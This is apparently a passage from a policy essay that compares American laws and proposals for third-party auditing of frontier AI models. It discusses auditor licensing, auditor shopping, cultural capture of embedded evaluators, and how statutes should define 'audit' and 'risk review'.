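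A pledge depends mostly on reputation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of the models. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers and so would be the obvious agency to pursue a company that falsely advertised a clean audit.

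Precise wording is therefore useful even in a voluntary pledge. If a company promises an opinion on 12 listed controls by 30 June, anyone can see on 1 July whether it kept its word. Showing that a company has failed to "partner with" an auditor is much harder. Customers can also turn a pledge into a contract term. For example, a hospital that buys access to a model could agree to renew only if it receives the audit report.

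### What American lawmakers and companies are asking for

Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The American measures use similar words for quite different requests.

The table's entries for Illinois, Virginia and two of the California measures rely on the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones. Washenko (2026) reported on the newer California Assure Act on 7 December, in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, covers both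 the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, and the talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* is a critical essay on New York's RAISE Act.

The last two rows come from Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would authorise to check AI companies.

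| Measure | What it asks for | Closest tool | What a drafter should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | A yearly independent audit of frontier developers, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication | Compliance audit | May the auditor criticise a safety framework that the company wrote? |
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Working groups to set standards and procedures for IVOs | None yet; it prepares for audits | Who sits in the groups? |
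| California AB 1405 (enacted) | A state register of AI auditors, and a ban on unregistered audits | None; it regulates assessors | What counts as an audit? |
| Virginia HB 797 (enacted) | A study of how the state should license IVOs | None; it prepares to regulate assessors | What skill would a licence prove? |
| New York RAISE Act (enacted) | Developers must follow their own safety frameworks | A compliance duty, with little outside checking according to its critic | How demanding must a framework be? |
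| California Assure Act (proposed) | Outside safety auditors inside major AI companies, with state rules covering more companies and model development | Audit or risk review, depending on their task | What must they find out? |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed in the US House) | Outside evaluators inside frontier developers | Evaluation or risk review | Who must act on what they find? |
| Industry standards body (under discussion) | Tests of advanced models before release | Evaluation | Can it stop a release? |
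| Anthropic's policy framework (a proposal) | Qualified independent evaluators, with standards, licensing and pooled funding | Several | Who controls the money? |
| Fathom's IVO model (a proposal) | Licensed private bodies that check volunteers against government safety standards | Certification | What does a certificate protect a company from? |

The Illinois law is the only enacted measure that requires frontier developers to undergo regular outside audits. It deals with many of the nine points, including access and publication, but its audit criteria may be weak. Illinois also requires each developer to write and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework has to pass a company that promised very little. The essay on the RAISE Act makes the same objection to New York's law, arguing that it will reward frameworks which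 "minimise the risk of non-compliance findings". A legislature could reduce the problem by setting minimum contents for a framework. It could also let the auditor comment on the framework's quality in a separate section that carries no verdict.

The proposals to embed evaluators specify where outsiders will work, but a drafter still has to say what they must find out. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) has this problem in its title. Embedding may also make outsiders less willing to criticise. In Krywko's article, Chiodo pictures auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But auditors need to talk to staff, so keeping them out of the building isn't a good answer. A law could instead limit each evaluator to, say, 18 months at one company and require a second team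 that has never worked there to review the findings.

The model for the industry body comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, but a federal agency oversees it, most brokers dealing with the public have to join, and it can fine or expel them. An association of AI companies with no law behind it would have FINRA's structure but not much of its power. Elon Musk's suggestion that rival developers test one another's models has a similar weakness. A rival has the skill and the motive to find faults, but also a motive to go easy if its own model will be tested next.

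### How a third-party regime can fail

In September, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways that risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people.

Each of these failures can start with a drafting decision. A law that covers only models on sale would miss a more capable one that a company uses internally. If the law defines harm as catastrophe, the auditor has no reason to look at a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice. A law also risks protecting companies through the benefits it attaches to a pass. Fathom says that companies that opt in would earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". If that clarity included a defence in court, someone harmed by a model would have to overcome the certificate, even if the standard behind it had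 never covered that kind of harm. A drafter can limit the damage by applying the defence only to harms that the assessor examined.

Miranda Bogen of CDT once led responsible AI work at Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed standards for measurement, a way to tell outside parties about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities. Her list covers a gap in the accord, under which a board committee hears about failures but nobody has to tell the customers.

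A more basic difficulty is that drafters may be asking for something nobody can do well yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement about which risks are most important. This is a good reason to keep particular tests and scores out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to delay rules on access, publication and duties to respond, which a legislature can set without solving the measurement problem.

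### Should assessors need a licence?

One argument for licensing assessors is that companies choose who assesses them. AI safety claims currently rest on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Many assessors are also small enough to depend on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Buyers can't easily tell a good assessor from a bad one, particularly in a field that Groves and colleagues found fragmented and largely ad hoc. A licence would give buyers some assurance of competence, and the risk of losing it would give assessors a reason to do more than please the client.

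Opponents of licensing can point out that a licence has to certify some skill, and Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. A state that began licensing now would probably base licences on what it could verify, such as years of experience in accounting or computer security. That would favour established firms like Desai's and might exclude the few people who know how to tell whether a model detects that it is being tested. Qualified assessors are already scarce, and having fewer would raise fees and lengthen waits.

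Both sides can use the comparison with accountancy that supporters often make. The Transparency Coalition notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company that hid its debts, and concludes that auditors have strong reasons to be honest. Opponents can reply that Andersen approved the accounts even though it was a licensed firm with a great deal to lose.

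Licensing also doesn't stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Suppose four licensed firms could audit a developer, and each has a 70% chance of objecting to a certain weak control. If someone else assigns one of them at random, the control has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer can quietly sound out all four and hire one that is satisfied, the chance rises to 76% (1 − 0.7^4), assuming the firms judge independently. A clearinghouse that accredits and pays assessors, as the federation proposes, could also assign them. Anthropic's framework would pool the funding too, and Fathom says it includes safeguards against shopping.

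Some assessors are less exposed to this pressure than others. Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* says that Redwood Research could survive losing its official relationships with AI developers. An assessor in that position may be more outspoken than a licensed firm with one large client, but could be silenced by a rule that only licensed firms may assess models.

The best compromise for now is probably to license only assessors whose conclusions have legal effect, for example because a company must pass their assessment before releasing a model. Other assessors could register and disclose their qualifications, clients and funding. California's AB 1405 goes further by banning unregistered audits. How restrictive this is depends on how easy it is to register and what the state treats as an audit.

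### Should the law define the words?

Defining terms such as "audit" makes reports comparable and duties enforceable. Suppose a state orders yearly audits without saying what an audit is. One developer files an opinion on 40 controls, backed by three months of evidence. Another files a letter from two red teamers who spent a week with its chatbot. Both have arguably complied, and the state will have trouble fining the second. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) observes that a check against defined standards can also trigger repairs or control access to a market. A regulator would struggle to bar a product because it did badly in an undefined examination.

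Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that experts at a joint workshop with Stanford and MIT called for better terminology, standardised practices and legal protection for outside evaluators. Legal protection depends on better terminology, because a law that protects "evaluators" from lawsuits has to define who counts as one.

The first definition adopted may persist after it has become too narrow. If legislators had defined an AI audit in 2021 as the calculation of an impact ratio, a developer could now meet its duty by calculating that ratio, even if its model was breaking into other companies' networks. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, notes that a third party who uses a different method can show whether a safety conclusion holds up. A definition that prescribed one method would rule out this check.

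A broad definition of "audit" causes trouble when the law also bans unregistered auditors. If California's register covered everything academics call an audit, ProPublica's reporters would have needed to register before comparing the COMPAS scores of Black and white defendants. And if Illinois, California and Virginia each define the term differently, a developer may have to pay for three reports on the same controls.

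Drafters can avoid much of this by specifying what an audit must include and leaving the method open. A statute could define an audit, for its own purposes, as an examination of a named subject against criteria fixed beforehand, carried out by someone independent of the developer who gives a written conclusion on each criterion. It could separately define a risk review as an inquiry into harms that the developer's controls may miss, with published findings but no verdict. An agency would set the measures and have to revisit them every two years.

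This would stop a company from filing a week of red teaming as an audit, or a checklist as a risk review. Lawyers would still argue about "independent", and two years is a long time when models change every few months. The statute should also state that its definitions apply only to work done to satisfy it. A researcher who sends paired résumés to a hiring tool could then still call her experiment an audit, as her field has for decades, provided she didn't present it as the audit the law requires.
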